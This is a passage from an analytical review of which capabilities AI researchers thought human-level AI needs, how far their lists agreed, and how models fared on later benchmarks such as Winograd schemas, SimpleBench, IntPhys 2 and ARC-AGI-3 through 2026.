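| Logic-based AI; reinforcement learning and rational agents | 3 | 13 | 23% |
| Logic-based AI; critics of deep learning | 2 | 17 | 12% |

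The cognitive science and reinforcement learning lists overlap the most. Hassabis and colleagues drew on neuroscience, so their list could belong to either school. Moving it to cognitive science lowers the overlap to 55%, so the lists by Sutton and Barto and by Russell were also close to those of the cognitive scientists.

Two decisions about how the lists were coded account for much of logic-based AI's apparent isolation. If the logicians get credit for compositional structure, and elaboration tolerance counts as reusing knowledge, their overlap with cognitive science rises from 23% to 42%. The critics' scores are low partly because Brooks's list is long and includes three items that nobody else named, each of which lowers the critics' overlap with every other school. There are so few items that changing one cell can move an overlap by several percentage points, so only the large differences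 mean much.

### Why did the authors agree?

The authors may have agreed because the three widely shared items really are necessary for human-level intelligence. The best evidence is that researchers who took different approaches named some of the same items. McCarthy described two approaches to human-level AI, which were to imitate the human mind or to study the problems the world presents and write programs to solve them. He took the second and Lake and colleagues took the first, yet both concluded that a machine needs commonsense knowledge and a model of what follows from an action. This makes it more likely that the requirements come from the problems themselves rather than from one research tradition. Both approaches still used people as the standard, though, since McCarthy had in mind a robot doing a person's tasks. A very different kind of machine might manage without something that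 people need.

Chiatti and colleagues studied the mistakes of HanS, a robot that patrols a university laboratory looking for hazards, such as a portable heater on a pile of paper. Its neural network had to recognize 861 objects in photographs from one patrol and got 272 wrong. For each mistake, the researchers marked which missing knowledge or ability would have helped.

Knowing how large things usually are would have helped in 74% of the cases. For example, the network misclassified 23% of the armchairs as paper bins. Reasoning about where things are would have helped in 66%. The only causal knowledge that would have helped was physical, although HanS would need other kinds to recognize that the heater could start a fire. Reading signs and labels would have helped in 30% of the cases, but was not among the ingredients the researchers had taken from theory.

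These results support the need for everyday physical knowledge more than the need for causal reasoning in general. They are also weaker than they look, because Chiatti and colleagues judged which knowledge would have helped but did not add it to see whether the mistakes disappeared. A network with better training might tell an armchair from a bin without any separate knowledge of size.

The lists may also agree only because their authors were all looking at the same failures. Lake and colleagues, Marcus, Hassabis and colleagues, and Sutton and Barto all discussed DQN, which needed hundreds of hours to learn a game. If so, authors who worked with other systems should have listed other gaps, and this is true of the learning item. All eight lists that include it date from 2016 or later, when deep learning was the dominant method. Neither list from logic-based AI, whose programs took in facts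 directly from people, includes it.

The explanation works less well for the other two items. McCarthy asked for commonsense knowledge and for reasoning about the effects of actions in 1996, long before DQN. But the programs of his time were brittle too. Expert systems failed on problems their designers hadn't covered, much as deep networks failed on problems their training hadn't covered. These similar failures could have produced similar lists, but they also suggest that the gap was not specific to one technique.

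The labels may also have been so broad that anyone could accept them. Ott complained that earlier papers with guiding principles for building artificial agents "often speak in vague generalities" and were likely to miss details that matter when someone builds a system. The split counts test this. Most of the agreement on the causal item remains, since six lists still include a model that predicts consequences, but little remains on the learning item. On commonsense knowledge, researchers could agree that a machine should know what happens to spilled coffee and still disagree seriously over what to build. McCarthy wanted facts in a logical language, whereas Hassabis and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from experience.

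### What happens when dependent lists are merged?

Many of these researchers drew on one another's work. Brooks reprinted Marcus's ten components, and Hassabis and colleagues borrowed the Characters Challenge. Lake and colleagues cited Davis and Marcus, as well as Marcus's earlier work on how badly networks cope with new tasks.

Several authors also relied on the same infant research. Elizabeth Spelke's work shaped the innate components Marcus proposed and is an important source for Lake and colleagues. She co-wrote at least eight of the studies behind Gunning's milestones for infants, including one with Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of Lake's co-authors. If this research were wrong about what infants know, several of the lists would share the error.

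One way to measure the effect is to treat lists that depend on one another as a single source, which names an item if any of its members does. The table below does this in three steps:

- Nine sources: the two lists that Marcus wrote or co-wrote become one.
- Six sources: Brooks joins Marcus's pair, and Lake and colleagues, Gunning, and Hassabis and colleagues form another group.
- Five sources: these two groups become one, which leaves McCarthy, Pearl, Sutton and Barto, and Russell on their own.

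| Item | Ten lists | Nine sources | Six sources | Five sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 7 (70%) | 6 (67%) | 3 (50%) | 2 (40%) |
| Learning from few examples and reusing what was learned | 8 (80%) | 8 (89%) | 5 (83%) | 4 (80%) |
| Causal and predictive models | 8 (80%) | 8 (89%) | 5 (83%) | 4 (80%) |
| Understanding language | 4 (40%) | 4 (44%) | 3 (50%) | 2 (40%) |
| Hierarchical action | 4 (40%) | 4 (44%) | 4 (67%) | 3 (60%) |

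Support for commonsense knowledge falls from 70% to 40%, because six of the seven lists that include it belong to the large group. Hierarchical action, which had much less support among the ten lists, overtakes it. The other two widely shared items start and end at 80%.

The last step is deliberately strict. A researcher can borrow an example without copying the conclusion, and Brooks openly disagreed with Marcus about how to test machines. Researchers may also cite one another because each had already reached the same view. Counting Russell's entry on language as a request for common sense would raise the final figure for commonsense knowledge to three sources out of five. Even so, much of the apparent consensus on common sense comes from a few researchers who read and worked with one another. The agreement on predicting the consequences of actions is broader, since it includes McCarthy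 in 1996 and Sutton and Barto in 2018, whose methods had little in common.

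## Which did only one or two schools name, and which were disputed?

Most of the rarely named items describe a problem that the author met while building a particular kind of system. Researchers who built other systems never met it, or met it in a form they didn't recognize.

### What the authors' tools made visible

McCarthy put knowledge into programs one sentence at a time. Anyone who works this way notices when a new fact, such as a missing oar, forces a rewrite, so it is natural that he asked for elaboration tolerance. His request for contexts as objects has a similar origin, because someone who stores thousands of sentences must track where each one is true. People who train neural networks rarely add single facts by hand, but they met a similar rigidity when the Breakout program failed because someone had moved the paddle.

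Brooks's entries on dexterity and on bonding with people came from his work on robots. Many authors wanted causal models, but only Pearl, who had developed a notation for counterfactual questions, asked for a calculus to answer them. A researcher who writes only conditional probabilities, P(y | x), can't express such a question and may not notice that a program can't answer it.

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent has to specify its task as a reward, and often has to divide that task into subtasks. Sutton and Barto knew that people still did much of this work by hand, and wanted agents to choose their own tasks. Choosing tasks is hardly an issue for a network that labels photographs, because the labels already define its only task.

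Marcus asked for transparency because he was writing about networks with millions of unlabelled weights. McCarthy had no reason to ask for it, since he could read every premise in a logical program. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) answered such complaints by arguing that human decision-making is opaque too. He also argued that people learn from more examples than we usually assume, which bears on Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs too much data. These replies show that some comparisons between people and machines are unfair, but not that opacity is harmless. A hospital might want a machine's reasons even if its surgeons can't fully explain their own.

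An item that only one specialist named could be a real gap that others were badly placed to see, or a difficulty specific to one kind of tool. It is more likely to be a real gap if someone who uses different tools independently supports the claim.

### Control over one's own thinking

Only three lists, each from a different school, include control over one's own thinking. McCarthy listed it in 1996 as introspection, and Russell listed it in 2019. Lake and colleagues came to it from psychology, through the way people switch between planning and habit.

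McCarthy and Russell may have agreed because they had the same kind of program in mind. A logical program can keep drawing conclusions from its premises forever, and a Go program can't examine every continuation, so both have to choose what to compute. DQN puts each screen through the same network and takes the action with the highest value, so it does the same amount of calculation for every move and has no such choice to make. This would explain why researchers who wrote mainly about such networks seldom mentioned the item. The two entries differ somewhat, because McCarthy wanted a program to notice when it lacked information as well as to use its time well.

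### Should engineers build structure in?

Marcus and, more cautiously, Lake and colleagues thought machines would benefit from some structure that engineers design. Sutton and a group at DeepMind wanted machines to learn as much as possible.

Marcus's best argument, drawn from his copying experiment, was that examples alone can't make a learner, however large, prefer one rule to another that fits them equally well. But the preference could come from a very general bias or from earlier learning on other tasks, so the argument doesn't show that engineers have to build in the concepts of objects, places and causality. His networks were also small and dated from the 1990s. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, judged that deep networks had since made significant progress on the limitations of such models.

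Lake and colleagues could point to a working system, their program for handwritten characters, which had pen strokes built in.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of AI. Most computer chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, though its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes in favour of deep learning.

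Sutton saw the same sequence each time. Researchers built what they knew into a program, and it improved. Later it stopped improving, and a method that relied on search and learning overtook it. He explained this by the falling cost of computation. If the cost halves every two years, the same budget buys only about 2.8 times as much computation after three years, so adding human knowledge may well be the quickest way to improve a program during a three-year project. After twenty years, the budget buys about a thousand times as much, which favours methods that can use the extra computation.

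He also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so engineers should build in only general methods for discovering that complexity. His examples of what to leave out were simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. A year earlier, Marcus had proposed building in several of these.

Sutton's history is good evidence that researchers overestimate the value of their own knowledge of a field, but weaker evidence about common sense. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and a speech recognizer's output can be compared with what the speaker said, but nobody has a complete set of rules for working in a kitchen. The winning method in vision had less built into it than its rivals, but Sutton acknowledged that it still had convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, which gives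 a network the translational invariance on Marcus's list. Sutton's argument is also hard to test, because he expected built-in knowledge to help in the short run. The success with handwritten characters counts against him only if systems with built-in knowledge keep their lead as computation gets cheaper, and he didn't say by when they should have lost it.

*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was a direct reply to Lake and colleagues by 19 researchers at DeepMind, including Hassabis and Kumaran. The DeepMind researchers agreed with the list of ingredients and added one more, autonomy, meaning that an agent should build its own models and learn how to use them with little help from engineers.

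Their best argument was that Lake and colleagues had picked unusually convenient subjects. Physics and psychology are mature sciences, so an engineer who wants to build in a model of falling blocks or of other people's goals can borrow from them. No comparable science exists for human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing the video game Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears, and how lives and levels work in games.

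Botvinick and colleagues also pointed to a rival system for handwritten characters, a deep network by Danilo Rezende and others that could produce plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once. Lake and colleagues had objected that the network first needed extensive training on other characters. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the stroke-based program also relied on prior experience, because its designers had drawn on their own long experience of handwriting. The network also worked on pictures of faces without any changes, whereas a program made of pen strokes is of little use for faces. This is a fair reply on flexibility, but producing new versions of a character is only one part of the Characters Challenge. Engineers also need to build their knowledge of handwriting into a program only once, while a network needs data for its training.

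Botvinick and colleagues accepted built-in assumptions as long as these were very general. One of their examples was a network designed to treat a scene as objects and relations. It learned efficiently how physical systems move, and could handle numbers of objects it hadn't been trained on. Sutton's rule against building in ways of thinking about objects would seem to exclude this design, so the two main opponents of hand-built structure also disagreed with each other.

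The dispute was about how specific the built-in part should be. Sutton wanted only search and learning, Botvinick and colleagues would add general assumptions about objects and causes, and Marcus wanted ten components. Lake and colleagues stayed neutral on where their ingredients should come from. Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, defends a moderate empiricism, which he describes as more resourceful than the version critics of deep learning usually attack. Botvinick and colleagues admitted that agents still needed better ways to learn from limited data, and thought the two groups might be "following slowly converging paths".

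### Is language a foundation or a product?

Lake and colleagues left language off their list because they saw it as growing out of earlier abilities. If they were right, researchers should work on those abilities first. Brooks also put a two-year-old's object recognition before a four-year-old's language in his nearer-term goals.

The best reason for this order is that speakers leave out what they expect listeners to know. Someone who says "She spilled her coffee on his lap" doesn't mention that the coffee fell, that it was hot or that he probably jumped up. A machine without that knowledge could process the words without understanding what happened. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus similarly distinguished recognizing the syllables in a sentence from understanding its meaning.

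People learn most of what they know, including subjects like history and chemistry, from other people rather than from handling objects. This is the best reason for treating language as a foundation. If the theory-building machine that Russell wanted could read, it could start from centuries of existing theories. Gunning's proposed librarian would have skipped an infant's experiences. Some leading deep learning researchers were keen to work on language early. According to Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Yann LeCun said in June 2015 that natural language understanding was the next big step for deep learning. He was stating a research priority, though, and his remark doesn't specify what else a network would need to take that step.

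McCarthy instead saw the foundation as a formal language in which people could tell a program facts. A program could use such a language without being able to hold a conversation.

The main question is how much of what infants learn from the world a machine could learn from text. Child development shows that physical understanding can come first, but not that it must. A clear test would be to train a machine on text alone and ask it about things people rarely write down, such as the cockroach in the wine glass. Success would show that a machine doesn't have to learn the way infants do, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the machine might only have needed more text.

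### Does intelligence need a body?

Researchers who said that a machine must take part in the world could mean that it needs a body, or that it needs to intervene, which is to change things and observe what follows. A program that plays Atari games intervenes at every step without having a body, while a factory robot that repeats one fixed movement has a body but learns nothing from using it.

The argument for giving AI a body is that everyday concepts depend on perception and movement. Brooks's two-year-old sees that a rock will do as a seat, and it is hard to define a seat without mentioning the size and shape of the person sitting on it. But a program with the right measurements could also compare the height of a rock with the length of a leg, or the size of Gunning's elephant with that of a doorway. A body therefore seems to be a convenient source of these concepts rather than the only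 one.

The case for intervention is stronger because it includes the mathematical proof behind Pearl's claim about passive observation. The shop owner who wants to know what happens if she doubles her price can find out by doubling it. This doesn't require a body, so a program that runs an online shop could do the same. The program may not even need to double its own price, because it could read about shops that have already doubled theirs.

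But other people's experiments cover only what they chose to test. A care robot in an unfamiliar house can't look up why this particular toilet doesn't flush. It has to try something and see what happens. Botvinick and colleagues gave another reason for learning by acting. An agent needs a good model of the world, but it also has to learn to make decisions with it, particularly when its goals change. They thought the model and the decision-making would fit together best if the agent learned both at once. Agents can learn by acting in a simulation, where mistakes do little harm, but a simulation contains only the causes and effects its designers put there.

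### Cremer's interviews

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 to study why experts disagreed about such questions. *Deep Limitations?* (Cremer, 2021) reports their views anonymously.

Eight of the 25 participants were machine learning researchers and seven were computer scientists in other areas. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Seven were professors, nine were postdoctoral or senior academic researchers, six worked at companies or institutes, and three were doctoral students. Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments rather than a representative sample, so her results can't show how common any view was. She preferred people who were nearby or already familiar with the idea of human-level AI, and most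 worked in or around London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco and Berkeley. She acknowledged a bias towards white men, who made up 23 of the 25. Several women but no men declined to take part.

Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer asked everyone about the limitations of deep learning as a route to *high-level machine intelligence*, which she defined as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Among other things, she asked what deep learning would never be able to do and whether the interviewee saw limitations that others had missed. She adapted the questions to each person's field, so she didn't ask philosophers about attacks on image classifiers. One person did all the interviewing, note-taking and coding, which kept the method consistent but meant nobody checked the coding independently.

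The interviewees named 40 limitations. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) restated the results of the same interviews as 34 capabilities. The table lists all 34, but its headings do not come from the paper.

| Subject | Capabilities that interviewees thought deep learning lacked |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Common sense; causal reasoning; object permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist); positing unobservables, such as intentions; analogical reasoning; mathematical reasoning; estimating uncertainty; forming theories and hypotheses |
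| Representation | Abstract representations; variable binding (attaching symbols to what the system has learned, so that it can reuse it); disentanglement (separating what it observes into parts and recognizing them in new combinations); concept formation; hierarchical decomposition |
| Language and images | Grammar; reading comprehension; answering questions about images |
| Learning and memory | Efficient learning; learning how to learn; applying learning across domains; continual learning; learning from changing data; learning from scarce or missing data; active, self-directed learning; learning everything relevant in simulation; scaling up without disproportionately more data; reinterpreting old data; flexible memory |
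| Goals and decisions | Coping with complex environments that give few clear rewards; producing a new way of valuing outcomes when the rules change; identifying the right measure of success; adapting decisions to time and context |
| Other | Choosing a network's design automatically; interpretability; conscious perception |

The interviews include all three items that were widely shared among the ten lists. They also independently support continual learning, which appears only in Sutton and Barto's list, and part of that list's entry on safety, because identifying the right measure of success is close to giving an agent the reward its designer intends. Producing new values when the rules change matches what Lake and colleagues wanted from a Frostbite player given a different goal. Adapting decisions to time and context is close to control over one's own thinking.

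Cremer's list omits dexterity and bonding with people. This isn't strong evidence that they matter less, because Cremer's definition covered only cognitive tests. The list includes interpretability, but describes it as something humans can do with a network, so Marcus was not the only one to mix engineering complaints with missing capabilities.

Cremer warned that some entries overlap, such as representation and variable binding, and that she couldn't show how many of the limitations were real or fundamental. Because she kept each expert's own terms, some entries might also describe the same problem under different names. The 40 entries therefore can't be compared directly with the 20 items from the ten lists.

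### Five questions with two readings

Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support their opposing conclusions. She found five.

- *Abstraction.* Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively? Optimists were impressed that networks found useful representations without human preconceptions. Pessimists thought truly abstract representations were still missing.
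- *Generalisation.* Should the ability of networks to generalise inspire optimism? Optimists pointed to how well trained networks did on test data. Pessimists expected each new feature of a problem to require disproportionately more data.
- *Explanatory models.* Is it necessary, possible and feasible to build compact causal models of the world with deep learning? Someone who thinks such models are unnecessary can be optimistic even if networks never learn them.
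- *Emergence of planning.* Will networks learn to plan over long periods if their environment is complex enough? Optimists thought reasoning and planning might emerge from larger systems, while pessimists rarely believed that data and computation alone would produce new skills.
- *Intervention.* Will deep learning support learning by intervening in a complex, real environment, and will it need to? An expert could doubt that networks can learn this way and still be optimistic, if other sources of data would do.

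The pessimists worried about how much data networks would need. Suppose a scene has ten features, each present or absent. That gives 1,024 possible combinations, and an eleventh feature doubles them to 2,048. A learner that had to see every combination would need twice as much data to handle the extra feature, while a learner that could separate the features might need only a few more examples. The dispute about abstraction was partly about which of these learners networks resembled.

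Researchers could at least build tests for explanatory models. MIT Technology Review described a data set of videos in which simple toy objects collide. Some questions about the videos only ask for a description, such as the shape of an object. Others ask what caused a collision, what will happen next, or what would not have happened without a certain object. Deep learning systems often got these causal questions wrong. A low score didn't settle the argument, because an optimist could see it as a target for the next system and a pessimist could see it as a sign of a missing idea.

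Some of the disagreement may also have been about words. Cremer noticed that experts seemed to use "abstraction", "generalisation" and "priors" (what a learner assumes before it sees any data) in different senses, and they disagreed about what counted as deep learning. For example, Marcus's copying network generalised to some new even numbers but to no odd ones, so two experts could agree on the results and still give opposite answers to Cremer's question.

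Cremer and Whittlestone also tried to map which capabilities depend on which others. They suggested that representations with variable binding support grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation, so at least part of language would depend on something more basic. But they drew the map without a panel of experts and called it far from definitive. A 2020 version, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, identified two capabilities that seemed to support many others. The 2021 version added a third, positing unobservables.

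### Absent now, or beyond the method?

Many of these researchers agreed about what was missing. Botvinick and colleagues accepted the ingredients proposed by Lake and colleagues, and every expert Cremer interviewed named limitations of deep learning. They disagreed more about what it would take to overcome those limitations. When deep learning had a gap such as grammar, pessimists thought an insight was missing, while optimists thought deep learning would get there eventually or that intelligence didn't require that ability.

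The optimists disagreed about whether AI needed new methods. One of Cremer's interviewees believed that existing techniques would work with as much computation as evolution had used. Sutton expected researchers to need new methods, since he and Barto had asked for networks that learn better step by step. He wanted these methods to be general and able to use more computation. The history of AI can be hard to interpret on this point because researchers often change their methods and add computing power at the same time. Smolensky and McCoy argue that the progress of 21st-century AI came partly from a new type of computation, as well as from more data and computing power.

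Few of the interviewees took a definite stance, and they differed mainly in how likely they thought each outcome was. One optimist argued that extreme pessimism requires a surprising amount of confidence. Some views of AI imply a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. Anyone who gives such views even 1% credence should put the overall chance at 0.5% or more. Putting it at 0.1% requires being at least 99.8% sure that all such views are wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but how much credence those views deserve is a separate question.

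Opinions on programming differed widely. Brooks listed it as something AI was nowhere near being able to do, while one of Cremer's interviewees thought that training networks on the code people share on GitHub was the kind of incremental progress that would lead to superintelligence.

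## What has become of the capabilities that nearly everyone named?

By late 2026, AI systems had partly acquired the three capabilities that nearly everyone named: commonsense knowledge, learning from few examples, and causal and predictive models. They passed early tests of each but then fell short on harder ones.

### Three grades

A capability is *met* if AI systems pass both the test proposed by the author who listed it and the harder tests that researchers devised later. It is *partly met* if they pass the author's test but later tests still show a gap, and *open* if they haven't passed the author's test.

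The author's test comes first because the author chose it before anyone knew how machines would do. If only later tests counted, a sceptic could answer every success with a harder test, and an enthusiast could pick one that some machine had just passed. Later tests matter too, because several authors proposed tests that turned out to be easier than the capability they had in mind. Brooks refused to propose tests. Others gave only examples, such as Marcus's made-up word "schmister", so the example has to serve as the test.

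Each widely shared item combines entries from several authors, so a machine can pass one author's test and fail another's. When that happens, the parts are graded separately.

### Common sense in text

Davis, who complained with Marcus in 2015 about the lack of benchmarks for common sense, had already helped build a small one. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, and Davis wrote most of its sentences, at about three pairs an hour. The best-known pair begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A program has to identify what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The program is given only one sentence of each pair, picked at random, so a trick such as always choosing the nearer noun works half the time.

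Programs beat the test in less than a decade. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance in a 2016 competition. In May 2019 a program scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had scored 90.1%. The successful programs were language models that had been trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar puzzles.

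Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, concluded that solving the schemas doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense. Other researchers had predicted this outcome, so it is hard to dismiss the conclusion as moving the goalposts. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

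*WinoWhat* (2025) also provides some direct evidence for their view. It reports that models did worse on reworded versions of sentences from WinoGrande, a larger collection of the same type. A statistical check on one family of models found no significant advantage on sentences they had already seen, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the drop. However, some of the models were old and small by 2025, and newer ones may do better.

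A later test, SimpleBench, was harder to beat. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes its more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at first, scored 41.7%. By late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%. In *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit gives 86.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 8 September 2026, but says it couldn't recheck the original page. Each person answered only 25 questions, so chance could move the human average by about five points either way. The best models and ordinary people are therefore roughly level on this test.

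AI systems have nearly acquired this part of common sense, mostly through general training on text. Nobody had to write the facts down by hand, which the Cyc project had tried to do.

### Everyday physics

IntPhys is a test of the kind Gunning suggested, based on what surprises infants. A video model predicts the unseen part of a video, and its error serves as a measure of surprise. If the model has learned how objects behave, its error should be larger when a ball vanishes behind a screen than when it rolls out on the other side.

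Meta's video model V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys, a test that used simple, not very realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and a moving camera. Each scene comes as four videos. In one, a ball rolls down a clear path. In another, a brick blocks the path and the ball bounces off. The other two show a ball passing straight through the brick and a ball changing course although nothing is there. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by judging the movement alone.

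On the hardest videos, whose answers Meta kept secret, V-JEPA scored 54.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, was the best model at 56.4%, and people scored 92.4%. The human score is a majority vote of three people, which probably raises it, but is very unlikely to explain the whole 36-point gap between people and the best model.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and later work found only a little more. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used classifiers to look for the answer in the internal signals of video generators and other video models, and found it roughly 55% to 68% of the time. This is the more generous test because it can detect information that a model holds but doesn't use.

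Engineers can also build in the knowledge that hidden objects still exist. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) mentions ADEPT, a 2019 system designed to keep an estimate of each object's state while it is out of sight, and PLATO, a 2022 system that receives scenes already divided into objects. V-JEPA passed the simple test without either feature, which supports researchers who wanted machines to learn such things from experience. Its failure on the harder test suggests that what it learned was closely tied to simple scenes.

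In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) tested three of the ingredients on Lake and colleagues' list: intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. They showed pictures to five language models that accept images, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and asked questions that psychologists had put to people. For intuitive physics, they used photographs of real block towers and asked whether each tower would fall. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, and people were right only about 66% of the time. No model matched people on any of the three ingredients.

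*Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025) reports that extra training on intuitive physics or causal reasoning improved models in the area they had trained on. Such gains are weak evidence of general physical common sense, because PhysNet had already shown by 2016 that a network trained specifically to judge block towers could learn that task.

### Common sense about people

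Language models soon began to pass written versions of false-belief tasks, such as Brooks's toy elephant example. Tomer Ullman suspected that the models relied on familiar wording. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he took a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate.

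Michal Kosinski then tested models with stricter controls in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions of the story correctly, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Larger general models had evidently overcome some of the weakness Ullman found, without any special mechanism for reasoning about beliefs.

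AI models are much weaker when they must work out what is happening by watching. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 522 questions about images and video clips that an attentive adult can answer without special knowledge. For example, models must say why a person in a clip stops running after a bus, or whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the 25 models tested.

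| Subject of the questions | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, past events and what happens next | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Objects and space | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| People and social situations | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and unstated context | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| All questions | 93.1% | 53.6% |

The test's design partly explains the size of the gap. Guo and colleagues began with 3,466 questions and kept only those whose answers every reviewer accepted, which made a high human score likely. Progress has been fast, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored 30.0%. But to match people, Astra would still have to improve by more than it did over Sol.

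Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction someone was facing. Another 41% came from failing to infer something out of view, such as a motive or an earlier event. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%. Marcus and McCarthy, however, mostly illustrated missing common sense with examples of reasoning. A machine that makes Astra's mistakes might reason correctly that a wide car doesn't fit into a narrow gap and still fail to recognize that a particular gap is narrow.

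Commonsense knowledge as a whole is therefore partly met. Machines have come much closer to Gunning's adult-like system than to his infant-like one.

### Learning from a definition or a single example

People easily confuse two ways a machine can learn. *Training* makes a lasting change to a network's weights. A language model can also learn *within a prompt*, using a definition or a few examples from the user without changing its weights. What it learns this way disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

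OpenAI's GPT-3 passed Marcus's schmister test in 2020, though only in an informal demonstration. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model definitions of made-up words and asked for sentences using them. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote about people who did this to each other for several minutes and then went out for ice cream. Marcus had said deep learning had no mechanism for learning a word from its definition, and OpenAI had not added one. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and the ability grew with the size of the model.

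Progress on the Characters Challenge has been less even. In *The Omniglot Challenge* (2019), Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum reviewed three years of attempts. They found notable progress on recognizing a new character from one example, though many researchers had changed the procedure in ways that made the task easier. They found less progress on the other tasks, and no network did them all. Two years later Reuben Feinman and Lake described a program that handled four of the five tasks. Like Bayesian Program Learning, it used pen strokes and a drawing procedure, but it added neural networks to learn how strokes usually combine. The best results on the whole challenge came from systems that engineers had designed around handwriting. The challenge's creators wrote both papers, and they had preferred such systems from the start.

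### Frostbite after 2016

The Frostbite challenge was mainly about learning quickly and flexibly, but DeepMind solved the scoring part first. Badia, Piot and colleagues reported in *Agent57* (2020) that their program beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. But it needed far more practice than DQN, with tens of billions of video frames for the game it was slowest to learn. Ten billion frames take more than five years to play at 60 frames a second.

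Other researchers worked on making programs learn faster. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues gave a program called EfficientZero two hours of play on each of 26 games, about as much practice as the professional had. It beat the human score on the median game by learning a model of each game and planning with it, as Lake and colleagues had recommended. It remained far below the human score on some games, including Frostbite.

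These benchmarks also measure only the usual score, not how well a program adapts to altered goals. The Frostbite challenge is still open as a test of training from scratch.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI tests let a machine draw on prior knowledge, as people do when they meet a new game. The first two show a machine a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and it has to work out the rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

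ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with a person:

score = (human actions / machine actions)²

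The score can't exceed 100%, and the human baseline at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, so trying everything at random earns a low score. A total of 62.7% could mean that a machine solved every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or that it matched the person on some levels and failed others.

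The results changed extremely quickly.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

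A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI recommended keeping the reasoning and compressing older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

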